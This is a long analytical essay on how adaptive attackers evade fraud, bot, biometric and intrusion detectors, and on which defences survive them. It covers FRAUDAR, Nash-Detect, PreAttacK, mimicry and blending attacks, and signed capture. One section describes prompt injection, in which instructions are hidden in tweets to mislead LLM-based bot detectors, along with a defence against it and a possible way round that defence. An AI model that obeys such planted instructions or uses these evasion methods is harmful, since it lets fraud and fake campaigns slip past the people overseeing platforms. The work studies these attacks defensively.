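SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) cites a DHS analysis of 3,024 combinations of products from an earlier test. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and convenience. SAIC has an interest in this conclusion, because its staff help run the DHS tests and the company argues in the same document for independent testing as a paid service. DHS's own biometrics director described similar results, telling a reporter that only 5% of the combinations verified at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's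 *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

### Video that never came from the camera

A liveness check can detect a fake only from signs in the image. When a camera films a mask or a screen, the image may show the mask's edge or the screen's glare. An injected fake has no such edge or glare because its data never came from the camera. A good deepfake may also blink or turn its head on request.

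Fake camera input is hard to prevent because the camera usually belongs to the person being checked. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) explains that ordinary operating systems and software cannot verify that data came from a real camera. A secure connection is not enough, because it protects whatever the device sends, including a fake. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes three layers of protection: the liveness check, a separate check that the video comes from a physical camera, and general IT security. The camera check is also difficult, because phones and computers vary so much that no single property is likely to identify a physical camera reliably.

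Tests of liveness checks and tests of injection detection therefore measure different things. ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard on presentation attacks, covers fakes shown to the sensor. A European specification from 2024, CEN/TS 18099, gives guidance on testing for injection and distinguishes the fake material from the method of inserting it. A tester has to vary both the material and the method, because a product might detect a crude face swap but not that the video had bypassed the camera, or the reverse. A2's perfect score in the rally was for presentation attacks, so it isn't evidence of how well A2 would detect either the fake material or the insertion method in an injection attack.

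In September 2026, DHS extended the rally to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The new tests should help buyers learn whether products that can stop a paper mask can also stop images from current generators. They will measure resistance to injection only if the testers bypass the camera and insert the fakes into the data stream, because a deepfake played on a screen in front of a phone is a presentation attack. The results may also become outdated quickly, as results for voice anti-spoofing detectors did when new speech generators appeared.

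### Attackers who adapt to one product

The rally tested active systems with live participants, but testers can compare passive systems on images collected in advance. A fixed set of images is fair to vendors because every product faces the same attacks. Howard and colleagues add that vendors must never have had the images, since developers can train on public collections and then score better than they would in use. Keeping the images secret prevents vendors from adapting to the test, but the results still don't show how well a product stops attackers who adapt to it.

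P9's rate of 1.7%, about one attack in 59, could arise in two ways. Every attack might have a small chance of success. An attacker would then need about 41 attempts for an even chance of getting in, and the operator might notice the failures. Or one attack in 59 might always work while the rest always fail. Anyone who discovered the working attack could use it on the first attempt against every account, so the 1.7% would be a poor measure of the risk.

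An attacker can look for that one attack by practising on their own account, where failures have little consequence. They can change the mask, the lighting or the phone and keep whatever gets them closer, much as the voice attackers in Hwang and colleagues' study did using a verifier's scores. To measure this risk, testers would have to give skilled attackers a set amount of time with each product and record how long they took to find a method that worked repeatedly. The result would depend on the attackers' skill as well as on the product, so such tests are harder to repeat and compare than tests that use a fixed set of images.

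## Which defences hold when the attacker responds to them?

Whether a defence lasts depends on what attackers must do to get around it, and how many accounts or how much money, time or reach they lose by doing so. Habib and colleagues' detector for repeated guesses, for example, would slow attackers who adapted to it but would not stop them. Few studies measure these losses, because doing so requires attacking the finished defence again.

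### Fake accounts that add ordinary activity

Sellers of fake reviews and followers have to link the accounts they control to their customers. To look normal, those accounts can also review popular restaurants or follow celebrities, a tactic known as camouflage. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents a detector that camouflage does not weaken.

FRAUDAR treats each review as a link between an account and a product, and looks for groups with unusually many links inside them. In its simplest form, a group's score is

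score = links inside the group / (accounts + products in the group)

Suppose ten fake accounts each review the same five products. The group has 50 links and 15 members, so it scores 3.3 links per member. Each account then reviews 20 honest products as well. The share of its reviews that go to the five products falls from 100% to 20%, which might get it past a detector that examines accounts one at a time. The group still scores 3.3, because the new links lead outside it. To lower the score, the operator has to post fewer reviews of the five products or use more accounts. Spreading the same 50 reviews over 50 accounts would cut the score to 0.9 but require five times as many accounts.

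The full version gives each link a weight of 1/log(d + 5), where d is the number of reviews the product has, so that popular products do not make honest groups look suspicious. Camouflage still doesn't help, because it doesn't change the number of reviews on the customers' products. Camouflage would help if the weight depended on how many reviews an account had written, since every extra review would then make the account's paid reviews count for less.

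Because checking every possible group would take too long, the program starts with all accounts and products, repeatedly removes the least suspicious one, and returns whichever remaining group scored highest. Hooi and colleagues prove that no group in the data can score more than twice as high as the one returned, which limits how many links a hidden operation can have. In their TripAdvisor data, 50 accounts promoting between 100 and 1,000 businesses would have to use fewer than 2% of the possible links to stay hidden, or less than one fake review per business on average. The calculation assumes that at least half of each promoted business's reviews are fake, so it does not cover an established business that buys a few fake ones.

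On Twitter data from 2009, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that followed most of the same 4,313 others. In a sample of these followers, 57% looked fraudulent or had been suspended or deleted, compared with 25% of undetected accounts with similar follower counts. But the data predated FRAUDAR by seven years, so the operators had not been trying to evade it.

Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020) did attack it in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a campaign that posted 450 five-star reviews for 30 businesses in a Yelp dataset. Four of their five attacks used 100 established accounts, each with at least ten or so earlier reviews. The simulated platform removed the most suspicious 1% of all reviews, and the researchers estimated how much the surviving fakes would raise the businesses' revenue. In the table, 1 equals the baseline revenue of one business, so a total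 of 4.9 across the 30 businesses is an average gain of about 16%.

| How the attacker chooses accounts | Gain against FRAUDAR | Gain against four other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Established, avoiding suspicious behaviour and connections | 1.42 | 4.89–4.91 |
| Established, avoiding suspicious behaviour only | 3.07 | 4.90–4.91 |
| Established, avoiding dense groups | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
| Established, at random | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
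| New, with one review each | 0.58 | 0.53–0.59 |

FRAUDAR was the only detector that noticeably reduced the gain from established accounts, but two attacks defeated it, one of which picked accounts at random. This does not contradict the proof, because the fake reviews were less conspicuous than the ordinary activity of established accounts. The 450 fake reviews linked 100 accounts to 30 businesses, which gives an unweighted score of 3.5. The roughly 530 established accounts in the same data had written at least 5,300 reviews of 201 businesses, which gives a score of at least 7.

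New accounts achieved only about an eighth as much as established ones. FRAUDAR accounts for little of that difference, because the gain was similar against every detector. The revenue model gives extra influence to reviews by established accounts, as Yelp does with its "elite" reviewers. An operator who wants that influence has to build, buy or steal accounts with a history, even when the detector fails.

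### Who else contacts the same people

The owner of a fake account can choose whom to contact but can't control who else contacts those people. Facebook's detectors already used features of an account's friends-of-friends, such as the average age of their accounts, because even coordinated operators find these hard to manipulate. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (Breuer, Tingley and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to new accounts that have no friends yet. Its detector, PreAttacK, uses unanswered friend requests.

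For each person a new account contacts, the program works out how likely a fake account would be to choose that person and how likely a genuine user would be. It then multiplies the ratios:

odds that the account is fake = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

If 5% of new accounts are fake, the odds that a given new account is fake start at 1 to 19. If the account then sent four requests, each to someone whom a fake account is three times as likely as a real one to choose, the odds would rise to 81 to 19, an 81% probability that it is fake. Requests that the account receives change the odds in the same way.

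PreAttacK reached an AUROC of about 0.9 once accounts had sent and received a total of 20 requests. Among fake accounts that befriended a real user, the median had sent and received 29 requests before the first acceptance, so Facebook could often act before a fake account befriended a real user. But if the scores followed bell curves and 5% of new accounts were fake, a threshold with 2% false alarms would catch about 40% of the fakes, and only about half of the flagged accounts would be fake. A flag could therefore justify an extra check but not automatic deletion. The test took its labels from Facebook's other detectors, so it counted any fake that they all missed as genuine.

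An operator could respond by contacting people whom other fake accounts don't contact. Breuer and colleagues argue that such people may be less willing to accept a stranger's request, and that if many fake accounts contacted them, requests to them would become suspicious too. The operator would therefore have to send fewer requests to each person and might have fewer accepted. Registering many new accounts to befriend one another does not help, because the model leaves out requests between new accounts.

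The researchers, three of whom worked at Meta, saw no sign that operators had changed their behaviour in response to the detector. They note that sophisticated operators tend to react visibly when Facebook adds a feature they can manipulate, so the lack of a visible reaction is encouraging. However, nobody tested the detector by deliberately trying to evade it, and an operator who succeeded might leave no visible sign.

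### Grouping posts and channels

Combining many samples exposes imitations that would pass individually, but only if samples that belong together can be identified. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) groups posts by user, time and topic. A detector first classifies each message as AI-generated or not, and the program then looks for groups with unusually many messages classified as AI-generated. Spreading a campaign over many accounts defeats grouping by user but not by topic.

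Suppose the message detector catches 70% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and a campaign puts 20 posts into a discussion. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Posts in the discussion | Flags expected without the campaign | Flags expected with it | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 23 | 4.2 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 113 | 1.3 |

A campaign that stands out in a small discussion is hard to notice in a large one, so an operator can hide by posting in busy topics. Each post then competes with many more for readers' attention.

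Grimme placed GPT-written messages in real streams of posts, and the method recovered clear patterns of small artificial campaigns. When applied to posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it detected growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This second finding is harder to interpret because nobody knows which of those posts AI wrote. Ordinary people also use AI to write posts, and many of them post about the same event on the same day, so some of the growth may not come from campaigns.

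Video platforms face the same problem when operators use AI to make every copy of a video slightly different. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes a system that a large video platform uses. One part links related accounts, and another recognises patterns in synthetic content, with help from language models adapted to spot new spam trends. In six months the platform removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters.

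That is an average of only 2.6 channels per cluster. Operators may already be running very small groups, or the system may be finding only fragments of larger ones. The number of removals does not show how many genuine channels the platform removed by mistake, or how many operators came back. The system saved about 83 hours of human review, half of the total. If that figure covers the whole six months, reviewers spent the other 83 hours on 130,000 channels, about two seconds each, so they could have checked only a small fraction carefully.

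An operator can respond by making new channels with no visible connection to the old ones. The cost depends on which signals link the accounts. A new name is free, but new phones and bank accounts cost money.

### A game between attacks and detectors

A designer can choose a defence on the assumption that attackers will respond to it. Suppose attack 1 does 1 unit of damage against detector A and 5 against detector B, while attack 2 does 5 against A and 1 against B. If the platform always uses the same detector, an attacker who discovers which one can do 5 units of damage. If the platform picks between them with equal probability each time, either attack does 3 on average, and knowing the odds does not help the attacker. If the attacker also picks between the two attacks with equal probability, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its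 own strategy.

Dou and colleagues built a larger game, called Nash-Detect, from the five attacks in the table and five detectors, including FRAUDAR. The attacker mixes attacks in proportions p, and the platform combines the detectors' scores using weights q:

combined score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + q₃d₃ + q₄d₄ + q₅d₅

The attacker chooses p to make the damage as large as possible, and the platform chooses q to make that maximum as small as possible. Nash-Detect looks for an equilibrium by playing 50 rounds:

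1. For each target business, the attacker draws one of the five attacks according to p and posts fake reviews.
2. The platform ranks all reviews by combined score and removes the top 1%.
3. The program calculates the damage done by the fakes that remain.
4. The attacker shifts p towards the attacks that did the most damage, and the platform adjusts q to give the most damaging missed fakes higher scores.

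Damage here means the estimated gain in a business's revenue:

gain = 0.035 × rise in average rating + 0.036 × rise in average rating from established accounts

Measuring the damage to ratings, rather than the share of fakes caught, changes which detector looks best. Suppose a business has no reviews from established accounts until an operator posts 15 five-star ones. If the platform removes 12 of them, it has caught 80%, but the remaining three still give the business a five-star average from established accounts. For most detectors in the experiments, the share of fakes caught could rise from zero to 80% with little effect on the damage.

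The researchers then tested the final weights against new sets of fake accounts, which used the same five attacks as in training, in equal proportions. On average, Nash-Detect allowed less damage than any single detector in two of the three Yelp collections, but FRAUDAR did better in the third. An attacker who responded to the finished detector would instead look for the attack it handled worst, or devise a new one.

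In some further tests, the attackers changed their behaviour during the game, spreading the reviews over 15 days and mixing in four-star ratings. The damage remained below the worst that any single attack could do to a single detector. That is a lenient standard, since most pairings of one attack with one detector allowed nearly the greatest damage in the table. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that an attack missing from the training set might get through. The game makes the platform harder to exploit with known attacks, but it cannot measure how hard it would be to find an unknown one.

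### Retraining on new attacks

Another approach is to collect the attacks that work, retrain the detector on them and invite people to attack it again. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) applied this to a detector of offensive messages. Paid workers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the detector labelled safe, and the researchers trained a new detector on those messages. From the second round on, workers had to beat both the original detector and the newest one. This tests how hard each new version is to beat, which a fixed set of old examples cannot do.

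Whether retraining helps depends partly on what the detector keeps from earlier rounds. *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic* (2020) repeatedly attacked and retrained detectors of malicious network traffic. With one retraining method, the detector resisted attacks from every round, but its training data kept growing, which could make the method impractical. With another, no version of the detector resisted attacks from every round, so success depended on which round each side had reached, which neither would know about the other.

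Experiments with social media bots have given conflicting results on retraining. Tian and Rizoiu's retrained detector kept most of its advantage when they trained new agents against it, whereas Kong and colleagues' detector kept getting worse even though they retrained it in every cycle. Tian and Rizoiu modelled their agents on campaigns that had habits to hide, while Kong and colleagues' bot had no such habits. The benefit of retraining may therefore last longer when the attacker cannot give up the behaviour that the detector has learned to recognise.

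A detector also needs realistic fakes to learn from. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models impersonate real social media users and paired the generated messages with human ones across several languages and platforms. Detectors trained on these pairs were more accurate than existing models. An operator could respond by switching to a model or a style of imitation that the pairs don't cover.

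Adding more training examples can also make a detector worse. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) trained detectors on scientific abstracts rewritten by different language model versions. In one experiment with 230 detectors, 22 typically missed more than half of the rewrites by versions they had trained on, and 18 of those 22 caught fewer than 12%. All 22 had trained on at least nine versions. Their false alarm rate was 1.16%, almost the same as the other detectors' 1.14%, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the failure. A platform that retrains regularly therefore has to test each retrained detector on old attacks as well as new ones.

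### Bot detectors built from language models

A platform can also ask a language model to read an account's profile and posts and decide whether it is a bot. The model needs no special training, but it reads text that the attacker wrote, which creates a new weakness. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) tested two ways to exploit this weakness on 1,000 bots and 1,000 people from TwiBot-20. In a rewriting attack, another language model makes the bot's tweets sound more genuine. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions to the detector among the tweets.

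Prompt injection reduced accuracy more than rewriting did. Llama 3, the most accurate model, labelled 91% of accounts correctly before any attack. Rewriting lowered this to 81–89% on average, depending on the technique, and injection lowered it to 42–57%. An attacker who uses rewriting loses some control over what the bot posts, whereas an injected instruction can leave the original message intact. However, a human reader may notice the instruction, and a simple text filter might catch a known wording.

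No single defence worked against every attack, so Orenstein and Birman combined several models in a system called LSABRE. Some models vote on whether an attacker has manipulated the text. If they decide so, the system adds warnings and guidance to the instructions before a final model classifies the account. The first two rows below are averages for Llama and Gemma, another language model.

| | Accounts labelled correctly | Bots caught | People wrongly flagged |
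|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 90.0% | 92.9% | 12.9% |
| After the attacks | 72.5% | 56.1% | 11.1% |
| With LSABRE, under attack | 86.2% | 85.5% | 13.0% |

The 92.9% comes from the full paper's results for the two models. A poster on the same work gives 80.3%, which cannot be right if the accuracy was 90.0% and half of the accounts were bots. The share of bots missed roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14.5%, but the poster's figure would make the defended system look better under attack than the original models were without an attack.

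The researchers chose LSABRE's components by how well they had performed against the same types of attack used to test it, although the paper describes those attacks as adaptive. The poster reports no new attack aimed at the finished system. The 86.2% therefore shows how well a defence can do against attacks its designers know. An attacker who learned how LSABRE worked might write tweets that the voting models classify as unmanipulated, because the system then skips the added warnings.

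The models also became less accurate without any attack. When the researchers repeated the basic test about six months later, Llama had fallen from 91% to 85% and Gemma from 89% to 79%, possibly because of updates to the models. A platform that relies on someone else's model may have to retest it even if attackers do nothing new.

### Evidence of origin

All of these defences rely on what an input looks like or how an account behaves, both of which an attacker can imitate. Evidence of origin is instead meant to establish where the data came from, usually with a digital signature. A camera or phone computes the signature from the data using a secret key held in a protected chip. Nobody can produce a valid signature without that key, but anyone with the matching public key can check one, and the check fails if even a single pixel has changed.

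| Evidence | What it establishes | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed capture | a device with a valid key signed this recording, and nobody has changed it since | film a mask or a screen |
| Device key | the device enrolled with the account is responding now | steal the device, or get in through account recovery |
| Live challenge | something gave the right response after the system asked | respond with a fast enough program, or pay a person |

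Signed capture is most useful against injection attacks, because a camera's signature can show that a video came from that camera. The attacker would then have to steal a key, tamper with the hardware or hold a fake up to the lens. A liveness check has some chance of catching a fake held up to the lens, so it is still needed alongside signing.

A signature alone does not show when someone made a recording, so an attacker could reuse an old signed recording. To prevent this, the system sends a new random number each time, and the device includes it in the data it signs. Device keys for logging in work the same way. Copying the owner's typing or voice does not help an attacker produce the signature. However, the key identifies only the device, so a colleague who knows the owner's passcode can use it, and a behavioural check may still be worth having.

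Challenges such as turning the head or reading out random digits stop simple recordings. They are weaker against current generators, because a text-to-speech clone can read any digits it receives. To pass, the attacker's program must respond quickly and convincingly enough, which becomes easier as generators improve.

On social media, evidence of origin can make fake accounts more expensive. If a platform allowed one account per phone, an operator with fifty accounts would need fifty phones. The rule would not stop an operator from paying fifty people to use their own phones. A signature also cannot show that an opinion is sincere or that a person composed the text they typed.

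If every phone signs photographs with its own key, anyone who sees two photographs from the same phone can link them, which could expose a protester or a journalist's source. Phones can share keys to avoid this, but cancelling a stolen key would then also lock out honest users, up to 99,999 of them if 100,000 phones shared it. Cryptographic methods can hide which phone signed while still showing that its key is valid, but they also make it harder to trace abuse to one device.

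The other part is excluding people who have old phones, share a phone or have none, or who cannot see, hear, speak or move as a challenge requires. A bank can demand signed video in its own app and serve everyone else at a branch. But a social network cannot reject every unsigned photograph, because many genuine ones are unsigned. A missing signature is therefore only weak evidence of a fake. Any alternative route also has to be secure. If someone who loses their phone can recover the account with an ordinary selfie check, an attacker can claim to have lost the phone and use a deepfake for the check.

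### Adding a sensor

A defence can also make attacks harder by measuring something the attacker has not learned to copy. For *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion*, Hyakuda and Jing (2026) built a glove with ten pressure sensors on the fingertips and finger joints, and a motion sensor at the wrist. The system identifies the wearer by how the hand presses and moves around each keystroke. It ignores typing rhythm, so an attacker gains nothing from software that reproduces the victim's timings.

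One of the ten participants was the genuine user, and the other nine took turns as an impostor the system had not seen in training. The system was trained on data from a desktop keyboard and tested on a laptop keyboard on a later day. Its equal error rate averaged 0.53% after three keystrokes, or about 0.8 seconds of typing, and 0.18% after five. These rates are very low, especially across two keyboards, but they measure how well the system distinguishes one person from nine others. A larger group might include people whose hands press and move much like the user's, and even among these nine, the results varied a good deal from one impostor to another.

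None of the nine tried to imitate the user, and Hyakuda and Jing state that they did not test attacks that reproduce pressure or movement. People might be able to learn to do this. How firmly each finger pressed provided much of the useful information. When the researchers removed that information from a version of the system that used only pressure, the equal error rate after five keystrokes rose from 2.7% to 13.5%. Pressure was also among the easiest features for Khan and colleagues' imitators to match on a touchscreen. Matching it across five fingers while typing is probably much harder, but an attacker with a similar glove and a recording of the victim could practise with feedback.

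Wearing a glove to type is also a heavy burden on the user. Hyakuda and Jing suggest that a ring, a partial glove or a pressure-sensitive keyboard could eventually replace it. Any such sensor adds another connection through which an attacker might inject false readings. The prototype sends its readings to a computer over a network, and an attacker who could substitute a recording of the victim's readings would not need to imitate the victim's movements. If the glove signed its readings along with a new random number each time, the attacker would have to steal the signing key or learn the movement.

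## What do these cases share, and where do they differ?

Five features recur in the experiments on fake accounts and on biometric checks. The table marks a feature as documented if researchers have measured or directly observed it, and as inferred if it only follows from how the attack works.

| Feature | Fake-content campaigns | Biometric authentication |
|---|---|---|
| The detector measures a proxy for where an input came from | documented | documented |
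| Genuine inputs vary enough to leave room for fakes | documented | documented |
| Standard tests used attackers who did not try to beat the detector | documented in part | documented |
| Feedback or a surrogate model guides the attacker | documented in experiments, mostly inferred in practice | documented in experiments, inferred in practice |
| The fake must still achieve its purpose, which limits imitation | documented | mostly inferred |

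Both kinds of detector score indirect signs of an input's origin, such as an account's activity or the sound of a voice, rather than the origin itself. The scores of genuine inputs and good fakes overlap, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis found with slow campaigns and Hong and colleagues found with cloned voices.

Researchers in the two fields test their detectors differently. Authentication researchers usually test with zero-effort impostors. Account researchers use fake accounts from real platforms. The operators of these accounts may well have tried to avoid detection, but not by the detector being tested. FRAUDAR's designers, for example, tested it on older Twitter data. Some account researchers did consider adaptation early. *Man vs. Machine* (2014) studied attacks on detectors of workers paid to produce fake activity, who can change their behaviour or contaminate the training data.

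Laboratory attackers in both fields learned from feedback or surrogates, as Le and colleagues' comment writer and Hwang and colleagues' voice search did. There is less evidence from practice. Breuer and colleagues noted that sophisticated operators react visibly when Facebook adds a feature they can manipulate, but that does not show how the operators find out about the feature.

The two cases differ most clearly in whether the attacker has to do more than fool the detector. A fake-content campaign also has to spread its messages, and in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's experiment, a campaign that slowed down to avoid detection sent far fewer of them. A forged login only has to be accepted, so copying the owner's typing perfectly doesn't interfere with the attacker's goal. Biometric imitators are limited mainly by their bodies and memories, as with the people who could not learn another person's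 walk. Having a further goal might matter more after the login, when an attacker has to swipe like the owner while looking for something. Khan and colleagues' attackers mostly succeeded at this, so any such effect was small.

### Break-ins disguised as normal program activity

Research on computer break-ins and malicious files provides a third group of cases for testing the list. Wagner and Soto's *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) studies detectors that monitor a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. The basic method records every sequence of six consecutive calls while the program works normally, then counts later sequences that are missing from the record.

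Wagner and Soto tested pH, a detector of this type that slows a program down as mismatches accumulate. With m mismatches among the last 128 calls, it delays each call by 2ᵐ units of time, so ten mismatches delay each call by 1,024 units.

They described the attacker's problem with two sets. A contains every sequence of calls that the detector accepts, and M contains every sequence that achieves the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when the sets overlap:

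A ∩ M ≠ ∅

A defender can shrink A by recording normal behaviour more precisely. An attacker can enlarge M by finding other ways to do the same harm, for instance by adding calls that have no effect. Nearly any system call could be used this way, because the detectors of the time ignored whether a call had succeeded.

Wagner and Soto began with an existing file-server attack that pH detected. Their search program found no version of the attack that pH would accept as normal, even with padding, because three of its system calls could not occur in any accepted sequence. They then dropped those calls, giving up the interactive control that the original attack provided, and changed the goal to adding an administrator account. For this goal, the program found a sequence of about 135 calls that caused no mismatches, although only eight of the calls carried out the attack. The original goal had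 limited how closely the attack could imitate normal behavior until the researchers changed it.

Wagner and Soto's result is narrower than its influence might suggest. They tested only one attack, one program and one detector, and they checked the sequence against a record of normal behaviour without ever running it as an attack on a protected machine. As they acknowledged, this shows that the risk exists but not how large it is.

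Later detectors replaced the list of calls with a provenance graph, which records how programs, files and network connections on a computer have affected one another. Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, attacked five of these detectors by adding activity that resembled that of legitimate programs. All of their more than 100 attack samples evaded all five detectors, without changes to the underlying attacks.

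*ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector whose performance stayed stable when its developers tested it with the attack code that Goyal and colleagues had released. The detector learns what each kind of program normally does, so activity that is ordinary for one kind of program is more likely to be flagged when another kind does it. But the attack code was written to beat older detectors. An attacker who knew about ProvAgent would presumably add activity typical of the program being used, which the test did not cover.

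Attackers can also evade a detector by tampering with the data it receives instead of changing their behaviour. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, checked 38 papers on provenance-based detectors and found that 28 either trusted the computer's activity records or treated tampering with them as outside their scope. Altering those records is much like injecting a video behind a phone's camera.

### Network traffic with ordinary byte counts

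By 2006, some malicious programs changed their appearance with every copy to avoid detectors that search for known patterns. The copies still did not look like normal traffic, and a detector called PAYL exploited this. It counted how often each byte value (0 to 255) appeared in a packet of data and compared the counts with averages from normal packets of the same length.

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, showed that an attacker could re-encode and pad an attack until its byte counts resembled the averages of normal traffic. The detector PAYL caught every attack they disguised with an earlier tool, but it missed the blended ones.

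The attackers in this study knew PAYL's method but not its stored averages, so they built a surrogate from traffic they could observe. They needed only 8 to 40 packets for each packet length, whereas the researchers trained PAYL on more than four million packets from 14 days of web traffic. The scenario does give the attackers a large advantage by assuming that they already control a computer that communicates with the target.

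Spreading the attack over more packets made each packet look more normal, because it left more room for padding. With 730-byte packets, two were enough to evade PAYL when its threshold flagged one normal packet in 10,000. The attack needed five when the threshold flagged one normal packet in ten, a rate few networks could tolerate. An operator who spreads a campaign over more accounts benefits similarly, because each account does less of the suspicious work.

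A more detailed version of PAYL counted pairs of adjacent bytes. It gave higher scores to both attacks and normal packets, so it needed a higher threshold to avoid false alarms and was only slightly better at catching the attacks. More detail helps a detector only if it separates fakes from genuine inputs by more than it spreads the genuine inputs apart.

Fogla and colleagues also proved that finding a perfect disguise against the pair-counting version can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This gave little protection, because any usable threshold has to allow some deviation, and a fast approximate method produced disguises that were close enough.

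Researchers still often test detectors without including attackers who adapt. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that the detectors it examined had originally been tested only on clean traffic, with nobody trying to evade them. It recommends testing against attackers who add ordinary-looking connections, and reporting how many they must add to evade detection. It also warns that if an attack cannot be applied to a particular design, that is not evidence that the design is robust.

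### Malicious files that resemble ordinary documents

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked PDFrate, a public website that checked PDF files for malicious code. Like Botometer, PDFrate scored each input by the votes of a random forest. It measured 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name, and its designers had published descriptions of 135 of them.

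The researchers could change 68 features by adding content that PDFrate counted but PDF readers ignored, so the malicious code still worked. They altered 100 malicious files, nearly all of which had originally scored 100%. An attacker who knew only the published features could lower the median score to about 33%. An attacker who also knew the type of model and had its training data could lower it only slightly further, to 28%.

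An inaccurate surrogate was good enough here too. One surrogate, trained on files the attackers collected themselves, correctly classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files. Attacks designed against it with Biggio and colleagues' method still lowered the median score to roughly a third.

PDFrate's designers anticipated evasion and proposed adding some disguised malicious files to the training data. This worked well against the disguise they had in mind, but when Šrndić and Laskov used a different one, the retrained detector's accuracy fell below 10%. Šrndić and Laskov traced the weakness to the detector's features. They argued that machine learning infers "causes from side effects", and an attacker can give a malicious file the side effects of a harmless one.

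Later attackers needed less information. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) described an attack that evaded PDFrate with very limited feedback from the detector. To strengthen detectors, *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) identified features that attackers cannot change in isolation without disabling the malicious code.

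Tong and colleagues retrained detectors on simulated attacks that edited feature values directly. Detectors that examine a file's structure were not well enough protected against real altered files until the simulation left unchanged the conserved features, which the attack needs in order to work. The resulting detectors also resisted several other attacks, while detectors retrained on one real attack remained fragile against the rest. Designers can therefore use the attacker's purpose to guide a defence if they can find something that every version of the attack must contain.

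Many features do not constrain an attacker in this way. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that inserting pages from a harmless document can raise PDFrate's page count to the largest value it can store and also changes many other counts.

### Does the list fit the older cases?

All five features appear in this third group, though some are clearer than others. The detectors used the order of calls, the frequency of bytes and the contents of a file as proxies for harmless intent. Normal programs, traffic and documents varied enough to hide attacks. The attackers planned using a copy of the detector, an estimate of its averages or a surrogate model. Each attack also had to keep working, which ruled out some imitations.

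Testing against attackers who did not try to evade detection is the shared feature that fits these cases least well. PDFrate's designers did simulate an evasive attacker, but they edited feature values instead of real files. When Šrndić and Laskov used the same method to make real files, the attack hardly worked, because changing one feature disturbed others. The designers' mistake was to prepare for one particular attacker, who turned out to be unrealistic.

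The good fit is also weaker evidence than it appears, because these three papers became well known for attacks that worked, and a detector that resisted imitation would be less likely to be the subject of such a paper. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that detectors' scores may reflect accidental cues in a test collection. A detector whose proxy is such a cue would be measuring how the data were collected, and an attacker might not need to imitate normal behaviour to evade it.

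### Where campaigns and logins differ

The shared features concern how a single fake passes a single check. Campaigns and logins differ more in what happens around that check.

| | Fake-content campaign | Biometric login |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a fake must resemble | genuine users in general | one enrolled person |
| Number of inputs | dozens to many thousands | one or a few |
| What counts as success | enough posts reach people before removal | one accepted attempt |
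| Whether testers know which inputs are fake | often uncertain | usually known in a laboratory |
| When a missed fake comes to light | perhaps years later, or never | often when the owner notices misuse |
| Usual cost of a false alarm | a genuine user loses a post or an account | the owner tries again or uses a passcode |

These cases are typical, but there are exceptions on both sides. Habib and colleagues showed that a statistical attacker can pass a login check by resembling people in general. False alarms can also be harmful in authentication, since someone who wrongly fails a remote identity check may be unable to open an account.

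The most important difference for research is whether researchers can tell which inputs are attacks. Khan and colleagues knew who was holding the phone during every attack, so they could count the successes. A platform can count only the fake accounts it removes. Researchers can open an altered malicious file on an isolated computer to see whether it still does harm, but they have no equivalent test for whether the person behind an account is sincere.

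How soon a missed fake is discovered also affects what a defender can learn from it. A bank whose customer reports a theft has a labelled example of a missed fake, perhaps within days. Twitter had still not suspended most of the newer bots when Cresci and colleagues checked them years later. A detector that retrains on its own past decisions could meanwhile have learned to treat such accounts as genuine. A fraudulent login can also go unnoticed if the attacker reads a few messages and leaves.

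### What accounts reveal about one another

The accounts in a campaign share an aim, so each can provide evidence about the others. Fifty accounts make 1,225 pairs. If all the accounts would normally match on some behaviour and the operator disguises the match in 90% of pairs, about 122 pairs still match, and each account matches about five others on average.

Suppose also that one in ten million pairs of genuine accounts matches by chance. On a platform with a million accounts, about 50,000 pairs would match, but the average genuine account would match only 0.1 others. The campaign stands out because its matches are concentrated in a small group. If the operator disguised 99% of those matches, the average campaign account would match only 0.5 others, and the group would be much harder to find. The operator cannot easily remove every match, because the accounts must keep promoting the same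 thing to function as a campaign.

At login, a biometric system compares one sample with one person's record. If a fake sample is close enough to pass, the system can't detect the mistake by looking at other accounts.

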